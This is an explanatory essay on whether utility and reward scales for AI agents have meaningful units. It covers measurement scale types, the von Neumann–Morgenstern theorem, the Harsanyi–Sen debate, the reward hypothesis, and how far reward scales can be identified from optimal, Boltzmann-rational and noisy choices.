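# Can utility and reward scales for AI systems have meaningful units?

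## What does it mean for a utility scale to have a unit?

In decision theory, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number, such that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number (the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). In machine learning, a reward function gives a number to each step of an agent's interaction with its environment, and engineers train the agent to maximise the sum. Researchers use both to describe what an artificial agent pursues and how well it does. Neither has a unit in the ordinary sense. A length of 3 is incomplete without a unit such as metres or miles, which anyone can check against a standard, but there is no such standard for utility. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the middle of the twentieth century about what, if anything, a utility of 3 measures. The disagreement matters for AI systems when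 someone compares two reward functions, adds the utilities of two agents or expresses an agent's capability as a number.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

The vocabulary for the problem comes largely from psychology. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation could be measured, and its members were still as divided at the end. The Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement. A scale's kind depends on how its numbers can be changed while it still serves its purpose.

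An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, permits any change that keeps the order. An interval scale permits only changes of the form x′ = ax + b with a greater than 0, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit or dates from one calendar to another. A ratio scale, such as length, has a real zero and permits only multiplication by a positive number. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, also describe an absolute scale, such as a count of the people in a room, which permits no change. They list cardinal utility, which represents sizes of difference as well as order, among the interval scales.

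Their test of meaningfulness follows from this classification. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. Suppose today's maximum temperature is 110 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 100. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the temperatures are 43.3 and 37.8, and the ratio is 1.15. The statement "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is therefore not meaningful. Ratios of temperature differences do stay the same. If three days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

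Suppes and Zinnes observe that if the choice of Fahrenheit were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish it from Celsius, and fewer changes of scale would be permitted. The same holds for utility, so anyone who claims that an agent has a real unit of utility needs to describe the experiment that would single out that unit.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utility earns its place among the interval scales through a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It starts from preferences over lotteries. As abramdemski, in *VNM Theorem*, sets it out, every outcome counts as a lottery, and so does any probability distribution over finitely many lotteries. Four axioms constrain the agent's preferences:

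- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, it likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between M for certain and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
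- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it still prefers L after someone mixes both, in the same proportion, with any third lottery.

An agent whose preferences obey all four axioms acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function u. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states that u is unique up to positive affine transformation. This means that any function au + b, with a greater than 0, represents the same preferences through its expected value, and no other function does.

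One half of this is easy to see. Replacing u by au + b turns every expected utility E into aE + b, which leaves the order of the lotteries alone. For the other half, take two functions u and v that both represent the agent, and two outcomes A and C of which it prefers C. By continuity, any outcome B between them matches a lottery that gives C with some probability p and A otherwise. Both functions must respect that indifference, so

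(u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)) = p = (v(B) − v(A)) / (v(C) − v(A)).

The probability p depends on the agent's preferences, so it is the same whether we use u or v. The values of v at A and C therefore determine its value at B, which is an affine function of u(B). The same argument works for outcomes outside the range from A to C, with the roles exchanged. For an outcome better than C, we find the lottery between that outcome and A that the agent considers exactly as good as C.

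### A worked calibration

Suppose an agent prefers C to B and B to A. We stipulate that A has utility 0 and C has utility 1. We then offer the agent a choice between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise, and vary p until the agent is indifferent. Suppose this happens at p = 0.7. The lottery then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so B has utility 0.7. Suppose the same method gives a fourth outcome, D, a utility of 0.25.

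A second analyst puts A at 20 and C at 120 instead. Every utility u becomes 100u + 20, which places B at 90 and D at 45. Only some statements hold on both scales.

| Statement | A = 0, C = 1 | A = 20, C = 120 | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is better than D | 0.7 > 0.25 | 90 > 45 | Yes |
| The step from A to B is 0.7 of the step from A to C | 0.7 / 1 | 70 / 100 | Yes |
| An even chance of B or D is worse than an even chance of A or C | 0.475 < 0.5 | 67.5 < 70 | Yes |
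| B is 2.8 times as good as D | 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8 | 90 / 45 = 2 | No |
| The utilities of B and D add up to less than the utility of C | 0.95 < 1 | 135 > 120 | No |
| B is better than A by 0.7 | 0.7 | 70 | No |

The third and fifth rows both involve adding the utilities of B and D, but with different weights. In an even chance, the weights on each side of the comparison sum to 1, so the added constant of 20 appears once on each side and cancels. In the plain sum, the constant appears twice on the left and once on the right, so it does not cancel.

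*Terminology suggestion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces a common mistake to the habit of counting utility in "utils", a word that suggests utility can be added and doubled like metres or kilograms. It proposes "degrees utility" instead, because people who use Celsius already know not to add two temperatures. One commenter objected that the new term is also misleading, because 54 degrees Fahrenheit is hotter than 34 wherever it is measured, but 54 degrees utility for one agent cannot be compared with 34 for another. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to "utils".

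Real calibrations also fall short of the theorem because nobody observes an agent's preferences over every lottery. Arbital's *Utility function*, an explanatory article for general readers, gives an agent utility 0 for no ice cream, 5 for vanilla and 8 for chocolate. This agent prefers vanilla for certain to a 50% chance of chocolate, and prefers a 70% chance of chocolate to vanilla. Arbital notes that a utility of 8.1 for chocolate would produce the same choices. In fact, these two choices are consistent with any utility for chocolate between about 7.14 and 10, and only further lotteries can narrow that range.

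### Utility, reward, return and value

Machine learning uses three quantities that are easy to confuse with utility. Reward applies to a single step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, usually with later rewards discounted. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. Value is the return an agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy. If the policy produces this run half the time and a return of 0 otherwise, the value of the starting state is 1.31. Utility applies to an outcome, and when the outcome is the entire run, the return serves as a utility function.

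Reward, return and value share one unit. If a programmer multiplies every reward by 10, every return and value is also multiplied by 10, but the ranking of policies does not change. A statement such as "the agent scored 2.62" therefore has the same status as the last row of the table, unless something other than the ranking of policies fixes the size of a reward.

### Three questions about units

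Three questions about units have different answers, and discussions of utility often slide between them.

We can stipulate a unit for one agent, as the calibration above did by using the gap between A and C. Suppes and Zinnes treat the gram the same way. They read "This sample weighs 1.679 grams" as short for a statement about the ratio of the sample's mass to that of a standard weight. Likewise, "B is better than A by 0.7" becomes meaningful once it is short for "B is better than A by 0.7 of the gap between A and C". A unit stipulated this way is a conventional unit, and it carries no information about the agent until somebody measures a third outcome against it.

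Preferences over lotteries do not give two agents a shared unit. The textbook chapter *Utilities* gives an example in which Alice and Bob rank the same books. Each puts the favourite at 4 and the least favourite at 0, and each is indifferent between a middling book and a 75% chance of the favourite, so both give the middling book a 3. Yet Alice's favourite may delight her while Bob finds the same book miserable and the others even worse. Bob's 4 could equal Alice's 0, and the procedure would not reveal it. A shared unit requires a standard for when a difference to one agent equals a difference to another. The agents' separate preferences over lotteries do not contain that standard, so rules for adding the utilities of several agents must get it from elsewhere.

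A natural unit would be one that an investigator discovers in the agent, as the imagined meteorological experiment would have discovered Fahrenheit. The noise in an agent's choices is one candidate. An agent that wavers between options close in utility, but never between options far apart, seems to supply its own unit. Even if two agents each had a natural unit, treating the two as a shared unit would require a further argument that a difference of one unit is equally important for both agents.

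### Does the scale measure an amount of anything?

Even the statements that remain true after rescaling are open to dispute. If B lies 0.7 of the way from A to C, one can still ask what quantity the 0.7 is a fraction of. The longest-running argument about this concerns human well-being. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility, that the overall ranking does too, and that the overall ranking follows the individuals' rankings wherever they agree. He proved that the overall ranking then maximises a sum of the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, on suitably chosen scales. Harsanyi took this as a justification of utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

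Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's result was about utilities and showed nothing about well-being. A ranking of lotteries has many numerical representations, and the expectation is only one of them. If we replace each utility u in the calibration above with v = eᵘ, A becomes 1, B becomes 2.01 and C becomes 2.72. We can then rank lotteries by the product of the v's, each raised to the power of its probability, instead of by the probability-weighted sum of the u's. The ranking stays the same, because the new formula is the exponential of the old one. But B is now only 0.59 of the way from A to C, instead of 0.7. No choice the agent could make would support 0.7 over 0.59 as a measure of how much better B is than A. We have a reason to prefer 0.7 only if we have already decided to represent preferences by expectations. Suppes and Zinnes point out more generally that the permitted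 changes to a scale depend on the numerical relations chosen to represent the facts, and that alternatives exist even for mass.

In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves accepts the mathematics but still defends Harsanyi. She traces the dispute to two views of what gives a term meaning. Operationalists require a measurement procedure, which lotteries provide. Primitivists consider intuition enough, and Sen did appeal to introspection. Greaves thinks both views are mistaken because operationalism would rule out "mass" and "force", which physicists cannot measure independently of each other, and primitivism would admit meaningless terms.

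She proposes that "well-being", as people used the word before decision theory, never referred to a specific scale. She compares this to movers asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the side, but not if it refers to the area of a face or the volume. Ordinary talk of size settles which cube is bigger, but not what "twice as big" means. If "well-being" was vague in the same way, Harsanyi made it more precise by tying it to lotteries, and Sen and Weymark's demand that he show utility to be *really* well-being has no definite content.

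Greaves is tentative about the premise. We ordinarily think that a hundred dollars helps a person in poverty more than it would help the same person when comfortably off, so our ordinary notion of benefit is not merely ordinal. She also considers scales that don't depend on lotteries. One would count the distinguishable levels of happiness between two states, and another would measure the physical quantity underlying happiness, such as the firing rate of some type of neuron. Either would supply a natural unit, if it existed. But Greaves doubts that such a unit would be relevant, because many distinguishable levels might separate two states whose difference nobody thinks important, while few might separate states whose difference is very important. A scale built on rankings of lotteries at least has some connection with what matters to the person.

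Her argument rebuts the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject. It doesn't support the idea that lotteries measure an amount that existed beforehand, because on her account there was no single such amount. The calibrated value of 0.7 can still safely be read as a record of the gambles the agent will accept. Calling it a strength of desire requires a further stipulation. Arbital makes that stipulation explicitly by defining a gain of 10 as something the agent wants twice as much as a gain of 5.

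### Comparing differences directly

An older way to obtain an interval scale needs no lotteries. Between the wars, Ragnar Frisch, Oskar Lange and Franz Alt worked out axioms for an agent who can compare differences in preference, judging for example that the improvement from A to B is greater than the improvement from B to C. Stevens built interval scales of sensation on the same kind of judgment. In practice, if A is 0 and C is 1, one looks for an outcome M such that the step from A to M equals the step from M to C, and gives M the number 0.5. Halving each step again gives 0.25 and 0.75, and further halving can reach any precision if there are enough outcomes to fill the gaps.

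Greaves notes that an ordering of differences fixes the scale up to a positive affine transformation only if the set of outcomes is sufficiently rich. In an example from Suppes and Zinnes, the values of four objects can change from 1, 2, 4 and 8 to 1, 2, 5 and 15 without changing the order of any differences, although the last step grows from four times the first to ten times. Even a careful ranking of the gaps between a few items therefore leaves room for the numbers to vary considerably.

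The two routes, direct judgment and choice between lotteries, can disagree. An agent may judge that M lies exactly halfway between A and C and still prefer M for certain to an even chance of A or C. Its lottery scale puts M above 0.5, say at 0.7. One can describe this agent as averse to risk in strength of preference, or deny that its judgment of "halfway" measured anything. Sen's side requires the first description to be meaningful. An operationalist will ask what choice the judgment of "halfway" could explain.

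A utility scale can also get a unit from addition across the parts of an outcome. If an agent's preferences about each part do not depend on the others, then under suitable conditions its ranking can be represented as a sum over the parts, and this representation too is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Greaves doubts that this independence holds for the ingredients of a human life, such as health and housing. A designer who writes down a reward function assumes that it holds for steps in time. Because the agent maximises the expectation of the sum, the designer also assumes that this additive scale agrees with the cardinal scale for lotteries.

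### When continuity fails

Everything so far has relied on continuity, the axiom that guarantees a point of indifference. Some preferences violate it. For example, a delivery system might compare outcomes first by the number of people injured, and by lateness only when injuries are equal. Let C be a punctual delivery with nobody hurt, B a late delivery with nobody hurt, and A a punctual delivery in which one person is hurt. The system prefers C to B and B to A. Now suppose it must choose between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If p is below 1, the lottery carries some risk of injury, so the system chooses B. If p is 1, it chooses the lottery, which is then certain to give C. No value of p makes it indifferent, and no real number can represent the utility of B. On a scale where A is 0 and C is 1, the lottery's expected utility is p, so B's utility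 would have to be at least as high as every p below 1, and therefore at least 1. But it would also have to be less than 1, because the system prefers C to B.

Such preferences are called lexicographic, or non-Archimedean, and they need a list of numbers for each outcome, here one for injuries and one for lateness. Each number has its own expectation, and the second expectation matters only when the first ones tie. The scale now has two arbitrary units instead of one, with no exchange rate between them. It is also less fixed, because adding any multiple of the injury number to the lateness number changes no preferences. When injuries tie, the addition shifts both options' lateness numbers equally, and when they don't, the lateness numbers aren't used. Ratios of differences in lateness are meaningful only among outcomes with equal injuries.

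This probably matters little in practice. People who say that no pleasure is worth any risk of death still accept the small risk of driving to the cinema. No finite series of tests could prove that the delivery system is lexicographic, because an ordinary system that puts B close enough to 1, on a scale with A at 0 and C at 1, would make the same choices at all the probabilities tested. A truly lexicographic system would also rarely use its second number, because almost every action slightly changes the probability of an injury and exact ties hardly ever occur. The delivery system would therefore pursue tiny reductions in risk even when this made the parcels late.

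## How much of a reward function's scale does behaviour reveal?

An agent's designer can look up the reward for any step, but an observer has to infer it from the agent's choices alone. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences it helps to represent. If they are right, an observer can recover exactly as much of the scale as those preferences determine.

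### How preferences over histories become rewards

The reward hypothesis, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts this hypothesis must deny that an agent could have incomparable or incommensurable goals.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what conditions an agent's preferences must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. Their outcomes are histories, which are finite, possibly empty sequences of steps, each consisting of an observation and an action. If the agent's preferences between lotteries over histories obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and we can define the reward for a step as the amount by which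 it raises u. But this reward may depend on everything that happened before the step, so computing it may require remembering the whole history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a fifth axiom.

Bowling and colleagues call this axiom temporal γ-indifference. It is easiest to see when the agent does not discount. Take any step t and any two histories g and h, and toss a fair coin. One lottery gives t followed by g on heads, and h on tails. The other gives g on heads, and t followed by h on tails. In both, the agent has an even chance of g, an even chance of h and an even chance of going through t. The axiom requires it to be indifferent, so

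u(t, g) + u(h) = u(g) + u(t, h), and therefore u(t, g) − u(g) = u(t, h) − u(h).

Step t adds the same amount whatever comes after it, which we can call its reward, r(t). If the empty history has utility 0, the utility of any history is the sum of the rewards for its steps. With discounting, the two halves of each lottery get unequal weights, and the utility of step t followed by history h is u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step.

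Some preferences fail the test. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 for itself, and strongly dislikes variation in its total. It will choose the opposite of whatever it received, so that the total is always 1. Because the agent wants to choose 1 only after receiving 0, no single reward value fits that choice. Bowling and colleagues note that a designer can fix this by including the earlier result in the current state.

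When the fifth axiom holds, it strengthens the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem by giving all steps a shared unit and making the rewards unique up to multiplication by a positive number. The rewards therefore form a ratio scale and not just an interval scale, though the choice of unit is still arbitrary. Suppose delivering a letter has a reward of 1 and delivering a parcel has a reward of 2. The agent is then indifferent between a history in which it delivers one letter and an even chance of delivering one parcel or having the empty history. So "a parcel is worth twice as much as a letter" is meaningful, unlike the earlier claim that "B is 2.8 times as good as D".

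### The discount as a rate of exchange

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a similar formula by another route. His outcomes are pairs of a starting state and a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. One of his seven axioms requires the agent to rank its plans in the same way just before an action as just after it. The utility before the action and the expected utility after it then represent the same ranking of lotteries, so each must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

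utility before = R + Γ × (expected utility after).

The constant R is the reward for the action, and the multiplier Γ is the discount. Γ acts as an exchange rate between utility after the action and utility before it.

The axioms allow Γ to differ between actions. In an example from Pitis, an agent walks forever along one of three parallel paths on a cliff. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back. The low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and routes that switch paths also have utilities. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the rewards that reproduce the other utilities give the high path −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that no fixed discount below 1 avoids the reversal.

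A variable discount solves this problem but makes the common unit harder to determine. Suppose part of the environment lies behind a one-way door. If we double every reward behind the door and halve the discount for passing through it, every policy keeps its value for an agent that starts outside. The doubling changes the unit of reward behind the door, and the halved discount corrects for the change. A fixed discount rules this out, but then the rewards depend on which discount we fix. Pitis shows that for any discount γ below 1, exactly one reward function reproduces the utilities of optimal behaviour. For the low path, which has a utility of 100, the reward per step is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 1 if γ is 0.99. An observer who does not know the discount therefore cannot determine the reward per step, even after settling the unit of utility.

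### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Most observers don't know an agent's preferences between all lotteries over histories, and typically see only one policy in one environment. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues set out which changes to a reward function an observer can't detect from each kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it. Three changes matter most here.

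**Positive scaling** replaces R with c·R, where c > 0, as in the earlier example of multiplying every reward by 10. It doesn't change the ranking of policies.

**Potential shaping** gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent in a hall can either leave the building for a reward of 5, or enter a side room for a reward of 0 and then leave from there for a reward of 6. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 5 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the agent goes through the side room. If we give the side room a potential of 4, and the hall and the exit potentials of 0, entering the side room earns 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and leaving from it earns 6 − 4 = 2. The return is 3.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 5.4, as before. Along any run, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, so the value of a state s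 under any policy falls by Φ(s). We therefore cannot tell from the agent's choices whether leaving from the side room earns more than leaving from the hall (6 against 5) or less (2 against 5).

This is consistent with the result of Bowling and colleagues, in which only the scale was free, because their agent also has preferences about histories that stop halfway. It would value "enter the side room and stop" at 0 under one reward function and at 3.6 under the other. An agent acting in an environment never faces that choice. As Pitis observes, it only chooses between futures that start from its present state, and shaping adds the same amount to all of them.

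**S′-redistribution** applies when an action can lead to several next states. It changes the rewards for the separate results but keeps their expected value for each state and action:

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)],

where S′ is the random next state. Suppose an action leads to a red or a blue room with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for red and 0 for blue have the same expected value as 5 and 5, or as 1,000 and −990. No policy in this environment gains or loses from the change. But if the probability of red rises to 0.9, the expected rewards become 9, 5 and 801. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Redistribution in one environment can give the expected reward any value at all for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ in another. The freedom disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, and not on the next state.

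### Termination fixes a zero

Adding a constant k to the reward for every step shifts the zero point of the reward scale. In an endless task with a discount factor γ below 1, this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because every return rises by k/(1 − γ). The shift is a case of potential shaping, with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state.

Adding a constant to the reward can change an agent's behaviour if the agent can end the episode. Suppose an agent earns −1 for each step in a room, including the step on which it leaves, and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once gives a return of −1 and staying forever gives −10, so it leaves. If we add 2 to the reward for every step before the episode ends, leaving at once gives 1 and staying forever gives 10, so it stays. Skalse and colleagues' definition of potential shaping excludes this change because it requires terminal states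 to have a potential of 0.

Behaviour therefore gives some evidence about where zero lies. If an agent can stop when it likes, its choices show whether another step is better or worse than being finished. But being finished has a reward of 0 only because the designer counts it that way. If we treated the end of the episode as an endless state and added 2 to each of its steps as well, the agent would leave the room as it did at first. The agent's choices reveal the difference between a working step and a finished one, but not the unit for measuring it. Zero here is a reference outcome, like the empty history above, rather than an absolute absence of value.

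### What optimal and noisy policies determine

An optimal policy reveals very little about the scale of the reward function. Skalse and colleagues show that it determines the reward function only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. To construct another reward function with the same optimal policy, one can choose any number Ψ(s) as the new value of each state, then set the rewards so that every optimal action yields exactly Ψ(s) in expectation, counting the discounted value of the next state, and every other action yields less, by any amount. If an agent always takes tea over coffee, the rewards might be 1 and 0, or 1 and 0.999, or 1 and −1,000. Seeing the agent in more environments helps, because some of them offer gambles, and the point at which it switches from one option to the other calibrates the scale, as in the example with A, B and C, though this gives at most an interval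 scale.

An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational policy chooses each action with a probability that depends on its advantage A*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, minus the return from behaving optimally throughout:

π(a | s) = exp(β·A*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·A*(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

The inverse temperature β is a positive number that says how sharply the choice responds to these differences. If β is close to 0, the agent chooses almost at random, and if β is very large, it almost always takes the best action. For any two actions a and b, the logarithm of the odds is

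ln(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = β·(A*(s, a) − A*(s, b)).

An observer who knows β can divide by it to get the difference in expected return. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a given β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Positive scaling is not one of these transformations, so the observer also recovers the scale. The same holds for a policy that maximises return plus a bonus for randomness weighted by 1/β, another common model of a noisy agent.

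The noise helps only because its amount depends on how much reward is at stake. If an agent instead took the best action nine times out of ten and picked at random the rest of the time, its errors would be equally frequent whether a mistake lost 1 or 1,000 units of reward, so we could not infer the size of the rewards from them.

The results for other kinds of data follow the same pattern. In the table, "noisy comparisons" means that someone repeatedly chooses between two pieces of behaviour, and the log-odds of choosing the better one equal β times the difference in return.

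| Data | Changes the data cannot detect | Is the scale free? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | Positive scaling; shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy, β known | Shaping; S′-redistribution | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs, β known | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states; rewards for unreachable transitions | No |
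| Noisy comparisons of fragments of runs, β known | Rewards for impossible transitions | No |

Fragments are so informative because the comparisons include a single step against no step at all, which isolates the reward for that step. This assumes that people judge a fragment only by the rewards inside it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as also counting the value they expect after the fragment ends. Potential shaping then becomes undetectable again for two fragments that begin in the same state. It shifts the total value of both by the same amount, because anything else it adds to the rewards inside a fragment is subtracted from the value expected afterwards.

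Skalse and colleagues stress that all the "No" entries depend on the exact form of the noise. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that no realistic model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will ever be free of error. Most models assume that people discount at a constant rate and are risk-neutral, despite ample evidence against both assumptions. Such errors can distort the relative sizes of rewards. The absolute size has a further problem, which remains even if the Boltzmann model is exactly right.

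### Behaviour fixes only the product of beta and reward

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions whose rewards differ by Δ. The Boltzmann formula reduces to

probability of the better action = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δ)).

If Δ is 1 and β is 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. If Δ is 10 and β is 0.2, the product is still 2, so the probability is the same. The second case describes an agent with ten times as much at stake but a tenth of the sensitivity to a given difference in reward. Both cases predict the same choice probabilities on every trial, so more trials cannot distinguish them.

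More complicated environments cannot separate the reward scale from the inverse temperature β either. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies every advantage by c, and dividing β by c cancels the change, so c·R with β/c gives the same policy as R with β in every environment. The theorem on Boltzmann-rational policies is correct, but it recovers the scale only because it assumes β is known. An observer who wrongly assumes β = 1 will infer a reward scale equal to the true scale multiplied by the true β.

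Changes in behaviour are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the agent's probability of choosing the better action falls from 0.88 to 0.73 when it has to decide quickly. The log-odds have halved, from 2 to 1. Perhaps the time pressure halved β, or perhaps the agent now cares half as much about the difference between the two actions. To measure a change in β, the observer must assume that the rewards stayed the same, and vice versa.

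Choices do reveal the ratios of reward differences. If the log-odds are 2 for tea over water and 1 for coffee over water, then tea is twice as far above water as coffee is, whatever the value of β, provided it is the same in both comparisons. Under the Boltzmann model, noisy choices therefore give an interval scale even when no option is a lottery. An observer can also express all rewards in multiples of 1/β, but whether that is a natural unit depends on what the noise is.

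The ambiguity doesn't matter if a machine only has to maximise the inferred reward, because every positive multiple of that reward gives the same optimal policy. It matters when someone combines the reward with another quantity. Suppose an assistant can get its user the better of two options, but doing so incurs a penalty that the designer has set at 3. The assistant should do it if the user's reward gap between the options is 10, but not if the gap is 1. The user chooses the better option with probability 0.88 in both cases, so the assistant cannot tell from those choices which gap is correct.

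### When the planner is unknown as well

In the Boltzmann model, the observer is missing only one number about the agent's rationality. Mindermann and Armstrong drop that assumption in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the policy perfectly and looks for a pair (p, R) that produces it.

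Without further assumptions, every reward function is compatible with any behaviour. For any reward function R and any policy, some planner produces the policy from R, since a planner may ignore the reward function altogether. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the usual remedy, preferring simple explanations, does not help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and reward function.

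Their argument begins with a lower limit. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short extra program. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself. Three absurd pairs come close to the limit, because each needs only a few instructions beyond the policy:

- a planner that always outputs this policy, with a reward of 0 for everything;
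- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else.

A sensible account of a person, by contrast, has to contain a lot of information about their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as a bias also vary between cultures, and even within one person. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that the sensible pair is probably not among the simplest. All the results assume a programming language in which the basic operations are short.

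Whether or not the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior cannot distinguish a person who wants certain things from one who hates them and is systematically wrong about how to avoid them. Given any planner and reward function that together fit the observed behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward function and use a planner that reverses it back. The new pair fits the behaviour equally well and is about as complex as the original.

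Mindermann and Armstrong confine rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and call rescaling unproblematic because it leaves the order of preferences unchanged, but the method behind their theorem also applies to units. Multiplying all rewards by ten and dividing β by ten takes one short instruction, just as reversing the sign does, so a gap of 1 with β = 2 and a gap of 10 with β = 0.2 have about the same complexity. In the two-action case, the sign problem is part of the same ambiguity, since a gap of −1 with β = −2 also gives a product of 2. We exclude the negative solution by requiring β to be positive, which assumes that the agent is more likely to choose what it prefers.

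A simplicity prior might still favour one scale slightly, perhaps because 1 takes fewer symbols to write than 0.37. The favoured unit would depend on how the programming language writes constants, so it would be conventional, even though nobody had consciously chosen it.

Choices don't determine the relative sizes of rewards either, unless we fix the planner. Suppose the log-odds of choosing tea over water are 2, the log-odds of choosing coffee over water are 1, and water has a reward of 0. With a Boltzmann planner at β = 1, tea has a reward of 2 and coffee a reward of 1. Another planner takes the square root of each reward before it applies the same formula. It needs one more instruction, but it produces the same choices from rewards of 4 and 1. Tea is now four times as far above water as coffee is, instead of twice as far, and no further choices between drinks could show which account is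 right. Choices between lotteries could, but only if we make another assumption about the planner, that it handles risk as expected utility theory requires.

Mindermann and Armstrong do not conclude that preferences are unknowable, since people constantly judge what others want and how rational they are, and often agree. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations cannot produce this agreement, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can plausibly settle the sign of a reward, and often its rough size relative to other rewards. It is much less clear that people share any assumption about β. Two observers who agree completely about what a person wants, and in what proportions, can assign different values to β and still predict the same behaviour.

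## Can choice noise or information supply a natural unit?

If we express every difference in utility as a multiple of 1/β, the agent's own inconsistency sets the unit, and nobody has to choose two reference outcomes. Psychologists have scaled sensations in this way since the nineteenth century. Economists have tried a similar method, counting the smallest differences a person can notice, and other researchers have tried to measure reward in units of information. All of these proposals face the difficulty that an agent can become more precise without caring more about anything.

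### From choice frequencies to a scale

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the strength of the impression an option makes varies from moment to moment, following a normal distribution, and that people choose the option with the stronger impression at the time. If the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing a over b is Φ(v(a) − v(b)), where v is an option's average impression and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry used a simpler formula, in which each option has a positive strength w and a is chosen over b with probability w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)). If we write each strength as eᵘ, this becomes the Boltzmann formula for two options with β = 1.

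An agent whose utilities for two options differ by one logit (a difference of 1 in the log-odds) chooses the better one with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73% of the time. Two logits give 88%, three give 95% and five give 99.3%.

In both models the noise has the same shape for every pair of options and only its centre moves. *Time will tell* (2018), a paper on recovering preferences from noisy choices, calls such models Fechnerian, after the psychophysicist Gustav Fechner, and traces them to a 1958 result by the economist Gérard Debreu. The shared shape makes the models testable, because the utility gaps inferred from choice rates must add up. If a beats b 73% of the time and b beats c 73% of the time, Bradley and Terry's formula predicts that a beats c 88% of the time. Thurstone's predicts 89%, so telling the two apart takes a lot of data or a longer chain of options.

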